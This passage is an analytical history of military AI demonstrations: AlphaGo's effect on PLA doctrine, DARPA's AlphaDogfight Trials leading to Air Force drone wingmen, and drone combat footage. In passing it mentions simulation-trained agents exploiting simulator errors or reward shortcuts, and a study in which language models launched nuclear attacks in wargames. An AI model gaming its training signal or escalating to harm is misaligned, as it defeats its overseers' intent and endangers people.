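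A game could carry unusual weight in the PLA because China's last war was in 1979, against Vietnam. The Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting* (2019), also by Kania, describes how the PLA tries to make up for its lack of recent combat experience with wargames, simulations and the study of other countries' methods. AI advice would also suit the PLA's senior commanders, who dislike delegating and sometimes bypass the levels below them to direct units themselves. But Kania points out that the same habits could make them reluctant to hand decisions to a machine.

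The American project Deep Green had already interested PLA writers in machine advice. DARPA ran it in the mid-2000s to develop software that would generate possible courses of action for a commander and predict their results. In 2016 Chinese command-and-control journals published papers that discussed Deep Green and AlphaGo together. Contributors included Hu Xiaofeng, a major general who designed wargames at the PLA's National Defense University. For people like Hu, who already wanted software to help commanders decide, AlphaGo was probably most useful as a working example.

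### Testing the "Sputnik moment"

Many accounts make the larger claim that AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment", comparable to the Soviet satellite launch that shocked the United States in 1957. Much of the evidence about the government comes from two professors who had advised it on AI and spoke to the New York Times in 2017. Quartz, which noted that the Times did not name them, repeated their account, as did a Center for a New American Security page (CNAS, 2017) and *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018). Because all three repeat the same account, they do not independently confirm it. The professors were well placed to know what officials were saying, but they were describing a civilian plan they had helped to shape, not a decision by the PLA.

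The investor Kai-Fu Lee also used the phrase, in a book passage published by the Asia Society, when writing about the mood in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, around the time of the Ke Jie match. His account is first-hand evidence about entrepreneurs and investors, but weak evidence about generals.

The PLA had been discussing intelligentized warfare well before either match. Pang Hongliang, a professor at the National Defense University, had written about it since at least the early 2000s, including a book. In 2015 Major General Wang Kebin, who headed the General Staff's informatization department, called intelligentization the current stage of China's information revolution. By December 2015 a team at the National University of Defense Technology was working on an "external brain" for command and control. On January 28, 2016, six weeks before Lee's first game, PLA Daily published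 an article by Pang announcing the dawn of an "intelligentization military revolution".

According to the Hoover Institution, PLA researchers had also closely tracked the Third Offset since its inception. This was the Pentagon's plan to keep its lead over rivals with AI, robotics and related technology, and American officials had adopted it partly because China was catching up. Kania cites Pang's January article as an example of the PLA researchers' interest. The plan predated AlphaGo's victories and was a more obvious reason to prepare for AI in war than a board game.

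Civilian planning had started too. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from May 2015, covered robotics and intelligent manufacturing and set a target for the domestic share of the autonomous vehicle market. The same year, the head of the search company Baidu was lobbying for a national "China Brain" project. In May 2016, about ten weeks after the Lee match, four government departments issued a three-year AI plan under the 2015 "Internet Plus" initiative. Officials had probably started work on that plan before the match, though they may have rewritten parts of it because of AlphaGo.

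The Chinese government's list of science and technology projects from the summer of 2016 makes an immediate effect from AlphaGo harder to believe. The 15 large projects were to run until 2030. They covered big data, intelligent manufacturing and robotics, among other fields, but AI had no project of its own until the government added "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" in February 2017, 11 months after the Lee match. If AlphaGo had made officials reconsider at once, as the two professors said, they would probably have put AI on the summer list, though the list may have been too nearly finished to change. The later addition fits a slower influence from AlphaGo, but it also fits a response to the US government's AI research plan of October 2016. Ding found evidence that Chinese planners used American AI strategy in particular as a reference point.

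In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. Its goal was to make China the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry producing a trillion yuan a year (about $150 billion). The military uses it listed included support for commanders' decisions, wargaming and simulation, and defense equipment. Ding argues that the plan formalized investments already under way and signaled their importance, and that crucial parts of it came from earlier science plans. Local governments had also begun to act before the plan, and Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier. Ke Jie lost to AlphaGo eight weeks before the plan was issued and three months after AI got its own large project, so his defeat came too late to have started the work.

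In Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*, Ding nevertheless calls the Lee match one turning point in how China saw AI, citing its nationwide broadcasts and search trends on Baidu. Nine days after the last game, the Boao Forum for Asia, a gathering of business and political leaders, used AlphaGo to open a televised debate on AI. *从AlphaGo到平行智能* (2016) ("From AlphaGo to Parallel Intelligence"), an essay in a Chinese science journal, also supports this narrower claim. It observed that the result had led more people to believe in a new age of "intelligent technology", after the ages of industrial and information technology. That sequence closely resembles the PLA's three stages, and people who already held such a view could now point to a widely known event.

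AlphaGo probably helped advocates of AI get attention, and it may have hastened some decisions. The PLA would probably have developed a theory of intelligentized warfare without AlphaGo, because it already had the term, specialists working on the subject and an American program to respond to. But it might have written less about machines that advise commanders and more about drones. In Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding says that the 2017 plan contributed to Western overestimates of Chinese AI. Ding's own rough index in 2018 had put China's overall AI capability at about half of America's.

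### Why winning at Go is not evidence about war

Go suits a program that learns by playing itself. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a computer can reproduce the game exactly. The program can play as many games as its computing power allows, and the rules determine who won each one, so it never learns from a wrong result. In war, a commander sees only part of the battlefield, and the enemy may have staged some of what is visible. Nobody can replay a war to see whether another plan would have worked. A simulated war depends on estimates of how often missiles hit, when fuel arrives and whether frightened soldiers keep fighting. A program trained on the simulation can learn to win by exploiting errors in those estimates.

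Wargames are closer to war than Go is. In the Chinese technical review *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (2023), Yin, Zhao and colleagues stress that in wargames the two sides are unequal, chance plays a more realistic part, and decisions carry high risk. In *From Chess to Warfighting* (2021), a study from Taiwan's defense research institute, Hsieh describes how researchers built on AlphaGo to tackle real-time strategy video games, and how the results encouraged China and the United States to try computer wargames. Hsieh argues that AI has to prove itself in wargames before it can contribute to military decisions.

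China moved quickly from Go to wargames. In September 2017, the National Defense University hosted the country's first national forum on AI and wargaming. A program called Prophet 1.0, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, beat human teams there seven to one with no human help. It won again that December, three to one. In April 2018, another "AI commander" beat human players six to two in a contest held by a state rocket developer. The PLA had been interested in computer aids since the 1980s, but Kania describes AlphaGo as an inspiration "of sorts" for this new work, and the contests repeated its format of a machine playing human experts.

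Prophet's scores show that it was good at the simulation. Its organizers planned to progress from simpler land battles to naval, air and cyber ones, and Kania expected any move from there to a real battlefield to be hard. Such programs can still be useful for training, because officers may learn from facing a skilled artificial opponent even if no one would let it command troops.

Some PLA writers expressed doubts early. A week after the Wuzhen match, Zhu Qichao, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wrote a newspaper article, *AI and the next revolution in military defense* (Zhu, 2017), that began with AlphaGo but dealt mostly with the dangers of military AI. He warned that AI was "far from perfect" and might never replace human ingenuity, and that an enemy could invade or damage it with malicious software. Lee Sedol, by contrast, could only try to outplay AlphaGo,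 and couldn't break into its computers or feed it a false picture of the board. Zhu also warned that an uncontrollable system could kill innocent people, and called for international law on AI weapons.

Zhu was writing in English for China Daily, so the article was partly diplomacy. "Cool Thinking on Hot Artificial Intelligence", published that September by Li Renbo and Huang Jin, is better evidence of debate inside the PLA because it appeared in Chinese on the military's own website. Kania cites it for the view that AI is not "all powerful" and that the PLA should choose uses according to real operational needs. These warnings were about AI in war generally and didn't depend on Go's rules or its perfect simulator. But they show that PLA writers recognized, despite the enthusiasm for AlphaGo, that war is harder for a machine than Go.

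### From articles to doctrine

Intelligentization gained the top leadership's backing in October 2017, when Xi told the Communist Party's congress that the PLA should accelerate it. His speech matters more than any article on the subject, because the PLA answers to the party. PLA-linked writers then wrote a great deal about it. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), published by the American research organization CNA, draws on 52 Chinese articles from October 2017 to December 2020.

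China's 2019 defense white paper, a public statement of its military policy, was more restrained than many of these writers. The English version, as quoted in War on the Rocks, says war is evolving toward "informationized warfare", while "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The PLA was therefore still preparing to fight with networked forces and expected AI-driven warfare to come later.

PLA institutions revise the text *Science of Military Strategy* every few years. The 2013 edition, from the Academy of Military Science, named materials, energy and information as the three essential elements of war, according to Japan's defense research institute, NIDS (2022). Mayer (2025) argues in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* that the 2020 edition marks "a decisive doctrinal turn" because it makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. The China Aerospace Studies Institute,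 a US Air Force body that published a machine translation, calls the 2020 text a capstone document on current military strategy.

Mayer's reading is probably too strong. The National Defense University wrote the 2020 edition, and a university's account of future war is not an order to the forces. In December 2024, more than eight years after the Lee match, the Taiwanese analysts Chai and Hsieh wrote in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* that the PLA might formally change its strategic guideline from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones.

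Go's influence on the later theory is hard to identify. Li Minghai, a senior colonel at the National Defense University, introduced the term "algorithm game" in early 2019. *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* (Wang and Dotson, 2019) examines the term. Li could easily have chosen it without thinking of Go, even though it sounds derived from AlphaGo. The Chinese word for "game" here, *boyi*, is also used in game theory and can mean any strategic contest.

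### What the PLA bought, and what its writers cite now

The idea's influence on equipment is much harder to trace. Nouwens (2025) concludes in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its current forces, because systematic information is lacking.

Some of the purchases and partnerships Kania found also began too early for AlphaGo to explain. The speech-recognition company iFlytek received its license to do business with the PLA in 2014. In July 2017 an institute of the National University of Defense Technology bought a workstation for deep learning, the technique behind AlphaGo. The timing is consistent with AlphaGo's influence, but AI researchers everywhere were buying such computers by then. No large purchase in the record is attributed to AlphaGo, and there is no evidence linking it to China's drones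 or robot vehicles, which depend on different technology and had their own programs.

AlphaGo's connection to Chinese military work is strongest in wargaming and command software. These were the subject of the 2016 workshop, and people at the same institutions later held contests between AI and human players. *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, an article in a Taiwanese naval journal, treats Prophet and a second decision system, Zhanlu, as signs that PLA wargaming has moved to data and competing algorithms. It warns that such software could infer the positions of hidden Taiwanese forces. That would be a serious military use if it works outside the simulation. But even here AlphaGo was only part of the inspiration, and the public evidence covers research and training, not fielding in combat headquarters.

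Chai and Hsieh expect American technology restrictions and other obstacles to keep China behind in military AI in the short term. They think the PLA can partly compensate by concentrating on particular kinds of operation or combining existing equipment in new ways, neither of which would look like a new program built around an AI commander.

PLA strategists now have events other than AlphaGo to discuss. On January 21, 2025, PLA Daily gave a full page to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), an article on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence. The article does not mention Go or AlphaGo. Its examples are large language models, the use of drones in recent wars, and an American wargaming study in which language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks". Rong and Hu write that the use of drones in these wars had already led many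 small and medium-sized countries to start buying them in large quantities.

The second author, Hu Xiaofeng, discussed AlphaGo alongside Deep Green in 2016, and he and Rong Ming also wrote about Deep Green together that year, so the change of examples does not simply reflect a new generation of writers. By 2025 they expected more from AI but also worried more about it. They think AGI could disrupt war far more than networks did, but they recall that many countries once expected too much of cyberweapons. They insist that AI must stay under human control. They also argue that the science of war has a practical side that AGI cannot grasp, which is close to the objection that a simulator differs from real war.

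One article can't represent the whole PLA, and technical researchers were still citing AlphaGo in 2023. The article's English translator says the larger worries it raised led to no visible follow-up. PLA writing on AI in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters, including procurement, links between sensors and command systems, and the use of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The PLA can install DeepSeek's models, which it could never do with AlphaGo.

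## The AlphaDogfight Trials and the US Air Force's drone wingmen

On August 20, 2020, a computer program won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced US Air Force pilot. In a dogfight, two aircraft turn around each other at close range, each trying to aim its guns at the other. Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, built the program, and DARPA staged the match as the finale of its AlphaDogfight Trials. In June 2026 the Air Force signed production contracts for uncrewed jets that will fly alongside its fighters, and the company that bought Heron is competing to supply their software. But the Air Force had been writing about drone wingmen since 2009, so the contest could at most have changed how soon they came, who built them, and how willing pilots were to fly with them.

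### Eight teams and a simulator

DARPA ran the trials as a cheap first step in a larger program, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), meant to make pilots trust autonomous aircraft. ACE would use dogfighting as its test problem, first in simulation, then on small drones and finally on full-size jets. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory ran the contest for DARPA, which offered no prize money. According to a technical paper by the laboratory's staff, *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), DARPA wanted to know whether a program could learn to dogfight, whether companies outside the usual contractors would take part, and whether a contest would speed up progress.

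The eight teams were Lockheed Martin (which makes the F-16), the Georgia Tech Research Institute, and six smaller companies: Aurora, EpiSci, Heron, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. Each team supplied only an agent, the program that worked the throttle, stick and rudder. The laboratory supplied everything else, including a simulator that modeled the flight of two F-16s much faster than real time.

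The laboratory also supplied opponents. The easiest, Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed. A harder one followed a script. If an enemy closed in from behind, for example, it might slow sharply to make the enemy overshoot. The best were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and settles on the actions that bring the most reward. The laboratory kept a library of its earlier agents and trained each new one against them, choosing the stronger ones more often. Once the new agent won often enough, it joined the library and training began again.

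A fight produces a score only at the end, which gives an untrained agent very little to learn from. Engineers can add rewards for useful steps along the way, but the agent may then earn those rewards in ways nobody intended. The laboratory preferred to start with easier fights and make them harder as the agent improved.

Heron also used reinforcement learning. Its agent repeatedly fought 100 other AI pilots so that it wouldn't specialize in beating one kind of opponent, according to The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight*. *AI Versus Ace*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the agent's practice at 4 billion dogfights, or roughly 12 years of combat experience. But 12 years contain fewer than 400 million seconds, which is too short for 4 billion dogfights. The number is about right if it counts the simulator's time steps, at around ten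 a second.

The teams met the laboratory's opponents in November 2019 and January 2020. At first the agents kept flying into the ground, but after four months the best agents' flying resembled a fighter pilot's basic maneuvers. The pandemic delayed the final, so DARPA added an online round in May in which the teams fought each other. It moved the final online too, and streamed it live over three days in August with studio commentary like a sports channel's. The recording has had more than 440,000 views.

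On the last day, Heron beat Aurora by 17 kills to 2 in the semifinal and Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4 in the final. It then faced a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, known to viewers only by his call sign, Banger. The two aircraft started each fight on equal terms, at various altitudes. Heron's agent turned straight toward Banger and usually hit him as they passed. In the fifth fight Banger swerved hard out of the plane of the turn and lasted longer, but he lost all five fights. He never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom.

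### How the conditions shaped the result

The agent's biggest advantage was perfect information. The simulator gave it the other aircraft's exact position and motion at every moment, wherever that aircraft was. No sensor on a real fighter can provide that at close range. A nose radar covers only a cone in front of the aircraft, and the opponent spends much of a dogfight outside it.

The fight was simplified in other ways too. Edward Hunt notes in *Welcome to the future of air combat* that it involved no missiles, radars, decoys or additional aircraft, and that fuel and rules of engagement didn't matter. To win, an aircraft had to point its nose at the other from within 3,000 feet, roughly the effective range of a gun. Hunt defends this as good experimental practice, since results are only interpretable when few things vary. But the agent looked only five to ten seconds ahead, and Hunt argues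 that a pilot who fought that way among several aircraft would almost certainly lose.

Pilots objected most to the head-on gun shots. US training rules forbid them because two aircraft pointing at each other may collide. Colin Price, who commanded a Navy F/A-18 squadron, explained in the military aviation site TWZ that pilots who can't practice the shot don't get into the habit of trying it. The shot is also hard, because a pilot has about three seconds to track the target, fire and get out of the way. Heron's agent sometimes came within 100 feet of its opponent, while the rules normally keep pilots at least 500 feet apart.

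This objection helps explain why the tactic surprised Banger, but it is weaker evidence that the tactic is useless. The rule is for safety in training, and an air force might risk a collision with a cheap drone in war. But a jet that destroys its target at 100 feet may suck the debris into its engine, so the attack the agent used most could have brought down its own aircraft.

Banger was at a disadvantage because he had to find his opponent by eye on a virtual-reality headset's low-resolution display, though the laboratory had added instruments meant to give him the same information as the agent. But sitting in a chair spared him the physical strain of the last fight, in which both aircraft turned for a long time at nine times the force of gravity. Price went home and took a nap after holding that for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge.

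The contest rules also barred the agents from learning during the tournament, which favored the human. Banger had watched the earlier rounds and changed his tactics from one fight to the next. Five fights are too few to tell whether he would eventually have found a way to win.

Price was nevertheless impressed. He thought the agent managed its speed and altitude more efficiently than a pilot who has to keep checking the instruments, and that its quick aim would carry over to missiles. He wanted software like this in his own cockpit to help him use his weapons. FedScoop reported that other experts were split about evenly over whether the trials meant anything for air combat or were just for show.

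The organizers conceded much of the criticism. A Heron representative named Bell said the format had put the human at a disadvantage (Sandboxx, *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*). Colonel Dan Javorsek, the former F-16 pilot who managed ACE, warned that simulation is "doomed to succeed" and that the agents might have been exploiting a quirk of the software (The Next Web, *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight*). DeMay and colleagues listed perfect information among the "unrealistic characteristics" of the win.

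DARPA was less careful elsewhere. Its acting deputy director, David Honey, declared in his speech opening the final that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use, before anyone knew whether an agent could beat a pilot. By March 2021 Javorsek had dropped the caveats too, at least from the slides of *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (Javorsek, 2021), which he presented at a defense industry conference. In one bullet point, he called it "not debatable" that pilots without AI would lose to an enemy who had it. That may turn out to be true, but five guns-only fights with perfect information aren't enough to establish it.

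### From the simulator to a real jet

Within three weeks of the result, on September 9, 2020, Defense Secretary Mark Esper told a Pentagon conference on AI that the "resounding victory" had shown that algorithms could outperform people in virtual dogfights. According to *A Fighter Pilot Will Dogfight an AI-Controlled Jet in 2024, Esper Says* (2020), he also said that the simulations would culminate in a real-world competition between full-scale aircraft in 2024.

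Esper publicized a contest that DARPA had already planned and gave it a later deadline, so his announcement is weaker evidence of a demonstration effect than it first appears. *DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials Competition, Final Round*, the Federal Laboratory Consortium's invitation to watch the final, describes ACE's three phases, including the one with full-scale aircraft. On the day of Esper's speech, a DARPA spokesman told Host (2020), of the defense publisher Janes, that the full-scale events would start in October 2022. The schedule in Breaking Defense put the first one-on-one live dogfights in early 2023.

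DARPA had expected to use L-39 training jets, or possibly F-16s. It ended up using the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 from the 1990s that the Air Force had modified to imitate other aircraft and later equipped to test autonomy. Software agents from ACE first flew it in December 2022.

The real dogfights took place over a couple of weeks in September 2023, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Software flew the X-62A, with a safety pilot in the cockpit, against an F-16 flown by a human. The two aircraft started with defensive maneuvers, moved on to offensive ones, and finally flew nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. According to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, DARPA said that the X-62A never broke the norms that human pilots follow for safe flight. ACE's engineers had written safety rules into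 the software that are meant to prevent the kind of flying that the winning agent used in 2020.

The software still didn't have to find its opponent, because pods on both aircraft shared their positions and movements by data link, as ACE's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, explained in TWZ's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*. Hefron said the data was noisier than a simulator's. Colonel James Valpiani, who ran the Air Force's test pilot school, defended the arrangement as a way to change one thing at a time, and said the team had still found many differences between the simulator and the real aircraft. It's a good way to run a test, but it left the hardest part of a dogfight out of the first real ones, which is tracking an enemy that won't send out its position.

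Officials announced the flights in April 2024 but kept the score secret, citing national security. Valpiani said there was no way yet to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning as safe to fly.

In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, sat in the front seat of the X-62A while software flew it in a mock fight. He said afterward that he would trust the software to decide whether to launch a weapon, though he also promised human oversight whenever weapons were used. The flight was a public show of confidence that came after he had made up his mind. He had announced plans for about 1,000 drone wingmen in 2023, and the Air Force had chosen two companies to build prototypes in April 2024.

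Early in 2026, the test pilot school let the X-62A's software handle some of the sensing. Over eight flights, the aircraft used a heat-detecting pod to intercept a crewed T-38 training jet 27 times. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* quotes a spokesman as saying that the software locked onto the target itself, whereas human operators had done this in the earlier dogfights, which the magazine dates to 2024. An intercept is simpler than a dogfight because the target is usually in front. The Air Force is now installing a radar on the X-62A and plans more elaborate tests in early 2027.

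These flights probably increased pilots' trust more than the 2020 result did, because they took place outside a simulator, under rules that pilots recognize, with test pilots on board. In August 2020, Javorsek said that fighter pilots didn't "inherently trust this stuff quite yet" but that the trend was moving slowly in the right direction, so the trend had started before Heron won. Price's article shows that the contest could make a skeptical pilot curious, but it is evidence about only one pilot, and YouTube view counts don't measure what squadrons think.

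### The wingmen came first

The Air Force's 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, which looked ahead to 2047, already described a "loyal wingman", a drone that would accompany a crewed aircraft, carry weapons for it and attack air defenses. A 2018 Pentagon roadmap, which Javorsek quoted in his slides, called for each operator to control several unmanned systems and become more of a "mission manager".

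Drone wingmen were already in development by the time of the contest. Boeing was working on one in Australia, and the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a jet drone developed by the Air Force Research Laboratory and Kratos, first flew in March 2019. That same month the laboratory asked industry for ideas for Skyborg, a program to develop software that could fly many kinds of cheap drones. In July 2020, a month before Heron's win, the Air Force chose Boeing, General Atomics, Kratos and Northrop Grumman to compete for Skyborg work worth up to $400 million. Skyborg's software first flew a drone in April 2021.

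So the contest did not supply the idea for the wingmen, and it's hard to credit it with their funding either. AlphaDogfight belonged to a five-year, $2 billion DARPA effort on AI that was under way before the final, and Skyborg had its own funding. The Air Force's big commitment to Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), its name for the wingmen it is now buying, came in the budget request of March 2023, two and a half years after the contest. By then, the X-62A had not fought another aircraft. ACE's results did feed into the CCA program, according to TWZ, but so did those of several other efforts.

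People disagree about whether dogfighting skill is much use to a wingman. A source involved in the work told TWZ that software able to dogfight by itself could do "pretty much anything else". The argument is that a dogfight is fast and dangerous, so software that can handle one should handle ordinary missions easily. Hunt was doubtful. He called the chances of an operational AI fighter dogfighting before 2040 "pretty low" and expected wingmen to start with more basic jobs, such as protecting radar planes. He also worried that an enemy could learn to deceive the software.

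Hunt's argument is more convincing, at least for the aircraft the Air Force is buying. Dogfighting is hard for people partly because they have to react in fractions of a second under high g-forces, which isn't a problem for a computer. A wingman has to tell friend from foe, work with others and handle enemy deception, and the contest tested none of these skills. Still, engineers learned from ACE how to put machine-learning software into a real fighter and change it safely, sometimes within a day, which would be useful to any wingman program.

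### Who got the contracts

On June 17, 2026, the Air Force awarded production contracts for the first CCAs to General Atomics, for the FQ-42, and Anduril, for the FQ-44. The two companies, neither of which had entered AlphaDogfight, had beaten Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to the prototype contracts in 2024. The Air Force invited all five to compete again for production and picked the same two, according to *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (Mehta and Marrow, 2026).

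The Air Force bought the software separately. It made six companies eligible to compete for work over six years and paid three of them to start immediately.

| Company | Part in AlphaDogfight | Funded in the first software phase | Builds a CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | None | Yes | Yes |
| RTX Collins Aerospace | None | Yes | No |
| Shield AI | Bought Heron Systems, the winner, in 2021 | Yes | No |
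| General Atomics | None | No | Yes |
| Lockheed Martin | Second place | No | No |
| Northrop Grumman | None | No | No |

The contest's clearest effect was on the choice of suppliers. DARPA had wanted to attract companies it didn't usually work with, and Heron was one of them. Shield AI, which already made software for small drones, bought Heron and gained a team that had just beaten Lockheed Martin at flying simulated fighters. Shield AI might have reached the CCA program anyway. Lockheed Martin had built fighters for decades and would certainly have been a candidate even without the contest. Two of the three companies with funding had nothing to do with the contest, so doing well in 2020 was not a condition of entry.

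The three are competing through two six-month phases, and the Air Force plans to choose a main software supplier by summer 2027, about a year after ordering the aircraft. It will pay the full license fee only if the aircraft's operators are satisfied with the software, which is the part of the program that AlphaDogfight was about. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* credits the aircraft to "decades of responsible, semi-autonomous flight development" and does not mention AlphaDogfight.

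The Air Force hasn't disclosed the value of the contracts. Its officials say each aircraft will cost about a third as much as an F-35 fighter, or less than $30 million. Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026) estimates that the first 150 will cost $4.5 billion, or $30 million each, but this estimate is based on the same price target, so it doesn't confirm it. For fiscal year 2027, the Air Force asked Congress for about $1.4 billion for development, $996.5 million to begin buying the aircraft, and $150 million for advance procurement.

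The Air Force has raised its planned number of drone wingmen. In June the goal was more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. By September it was planning on at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). A second type is at the concept stage, which could end by May 2027 with up to six designs going forward (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead*).

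The aircraft are at an early stage and have not reached combat units. *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the first FQ-44, which the Air Force calls the Fury, left Anduril's Ohio production line in July 2026. A Fury first fired a missile that same month, after the production contract, and General Atomics' aircraft did so in November. Both shot at digital targets over the Mojave Desert. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that both aircraft will take part in the Emerald Flag exercise this December, and that the Air Force won't discuss the test plans beforehand.

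### What the pilot still decides

The Air Force calls these aircraft semi-autonomous. They can maneuver by themselves but take direction from the pilot of a crewed fighter. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave a Fury "high-level directives" in flight, meaning the pilot chose the task and the software worked out how to fly it (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). Esper had promised in 2020 that AI would support human decision-makers, and Kendall made a similar promise about weapons.

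This arrangement may help explain why the program has done so well inside the Air Force. Horowitz's theory would predict resistance from fighter pilots, and AlphaDogfight showed them about the most threatening form of autonomy possible. Javorsek asked whether today's fighter pilots were "the horse-mounted cavalry of the 21st century". The Air Force chose to buy drones that give a fighter pilot more aircraft to command, an approach it had preferred since 2009 and that Heron's win did not lead it to abandon.

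Human direction could still be limited in practice, because a pilot in a fight has little time to supervise several drones and an enemy may jam the link to them. The software then has to act on its own, and what it is allowed to do with a missile in that situation matters more than how well it maneuvers.

### Chinese reports of AI dogfights

Chinese accounts of similar contests began to appear within a year of AlphaDogfight. In June 2021 PLA Daily reported that an AI opponent had "shot down" Fang Guoyu, an accomplished air force pilot, in simulated combat. Fang said the AI had been easy to beat at first but learned from each fight and used his own moves against him. If so, it could learn from its fights, which the rules had forbidden Heron's agent to do. The newspaper presented the AI as a training partner that made pilots better, but gave too little detail about the simulator to show what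 the AI knew about Fang's position.

In early 2023 Chinese aerospace researchers described a real-world dogfight between two small drones, one flown by AI on board and the other by a person on the ground. The AI won in about 90 seconds. This came some months before the X-62A's dogfights, so the American "world first" holds for full-size jets but perhaps not for aircraft in general. The drone dogfight was also much easier to do, because nobody was on board either aircraft and the human had to fly by remote control, without the view or feel of a cockpit.

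The similar format and the timing suggest that Chinese researchers had noticed AlphaDogfight, but they were already working on automated air combat before it. No purchase has been publicly linked to either report. China has been developing its own drone wingmen, and in September 2025 the PLA paraded several types of uncrewed combat aircraft through Beijing without saying how much of the flying or fighting the aircraft's software could do.

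## Combat video, the Drone Dominance contests and mass drone purchases

Combat video has probably done more than any race or simulated dogfight to make armed forces want drones. Unlike those demonstrations, it shows drones used against a real enemy. But somebody chooses which clips to release, so viewers mostly see the strikes that worked. They seldom learn how many failed, or what the artillery and infantry were doing at the time.

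### Azerbaijan's footage and the Bayraktar TB2

In the fall of 2020, Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces for 44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that ethnic Armenians had held since the 1990s. Azerbaijan's defense ministry regularly released videos of drones destroying tanks, guns and air-defense vehicles, and public screens in the capital, Baku, showed the clips. Much of the footage came from the Bayraktar TB2, a propeller-driven Turkish drone that carries small laser-guided munitions. The TB2 can take off, follow a route and land by itself, but a crew on the ground picks each target and releases the weapon.

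Foreign orders followed within months. In the spring of 2021 Morocco ordered 13 TB2s and Poland ordered 24, becoming the first NATO member other than Turkey to buy the aircraft. Poland's defense minister, Mariusz Błaszczak, said the aircraft had proved itself in wars. By 2024 the manufacturer, Baykar, had export contracts for the TB2 with more than 30 countries.

Some of this demand predated the footage. Qatar and Ukraine had bought TB2s before the war, and in July 2020 Britain's defense secretary, Ben Wallace, was already praising their performance in Libya. The TB2 was also cheap, and Turkey attached fewer conditions to sales than the United States did. Still, Poland's order is better evidence of a demonstration effect than anything that followed AlphaGo or AlphaDogfight, because the minister responsible for the purchase gave the drone's combat record as a reason for it. He referred to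 more than one war, so it's impossible to tell how much Azerbaijan's videos influenced the decision.

Scholars soon questioned what the videos had shown. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), by Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and colleagues, examines the fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. It describes air warfare as a competition between hiding and finding, in which drones are vulnerable to air defenses and electronic jamming and need support from other forces to be effective. Armenia's air defenses were mostly old Soviet models, so the clips showed what a TB2 could do to an opponent poorly equipped for this competition. Azerbaijan's most important victory was the capture of the hilltop town of Shusha, which produced much less video. Light infantry were largely responsible for it, fighting in fog that kept many drones out of the battle.

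Similarly, clips of Ukraine's TB2s hitting Russian columns circulated worldwide in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, but became much rarer once Russia had organized its air defenses.

The widely watched war in Nagorno-Karabakh came closer than any staged event to what Horowitz calls a demonstration point. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that wars among smaller powers are likely to speed up military competition in AI by demonstrating and spreading what works. They are less sure that this makes war between great powers more likely, which depends partly on whether the new weapons favor attackers or defenders. They also find that human skill, not AI, has so far spread from war zones to criminal groups.

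### From Ukraine to Washington

As the war in Ukraine went on, more and more of the footage showed much smaller first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot wears goggles, sees through the drone's camera and flies it into the target, where it explodes. Responsible Statecraft reports that Ukraine's defense ministry put the drones' share of destroyed Russian targets at more than 80 percent in January 2026. The ministry has an interest in reporting a high number, and Ukraine has often been short of artillery shells, so an army with plenty of shells might not need to rely on drones as much. But both sides are plainly convinced that the drones work, since millions a year is more than publicity would require.

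The first big American response was Replicator, which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023. The Pentagon planned to field thousands of cheap autonomous air and sea systems within 18 to 24 months. Hicks gave China's advantage in numbers as the reason, but the example came from the war in Ukraine, where the first system the Pentagon publicly chose, the Switchblade 600 attack drone, had already seen combat. In January 2025, *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) described the effort's prospects as doubtful. When the deadline passed that August, the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of systems instead of thousands. A new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, took over the work.

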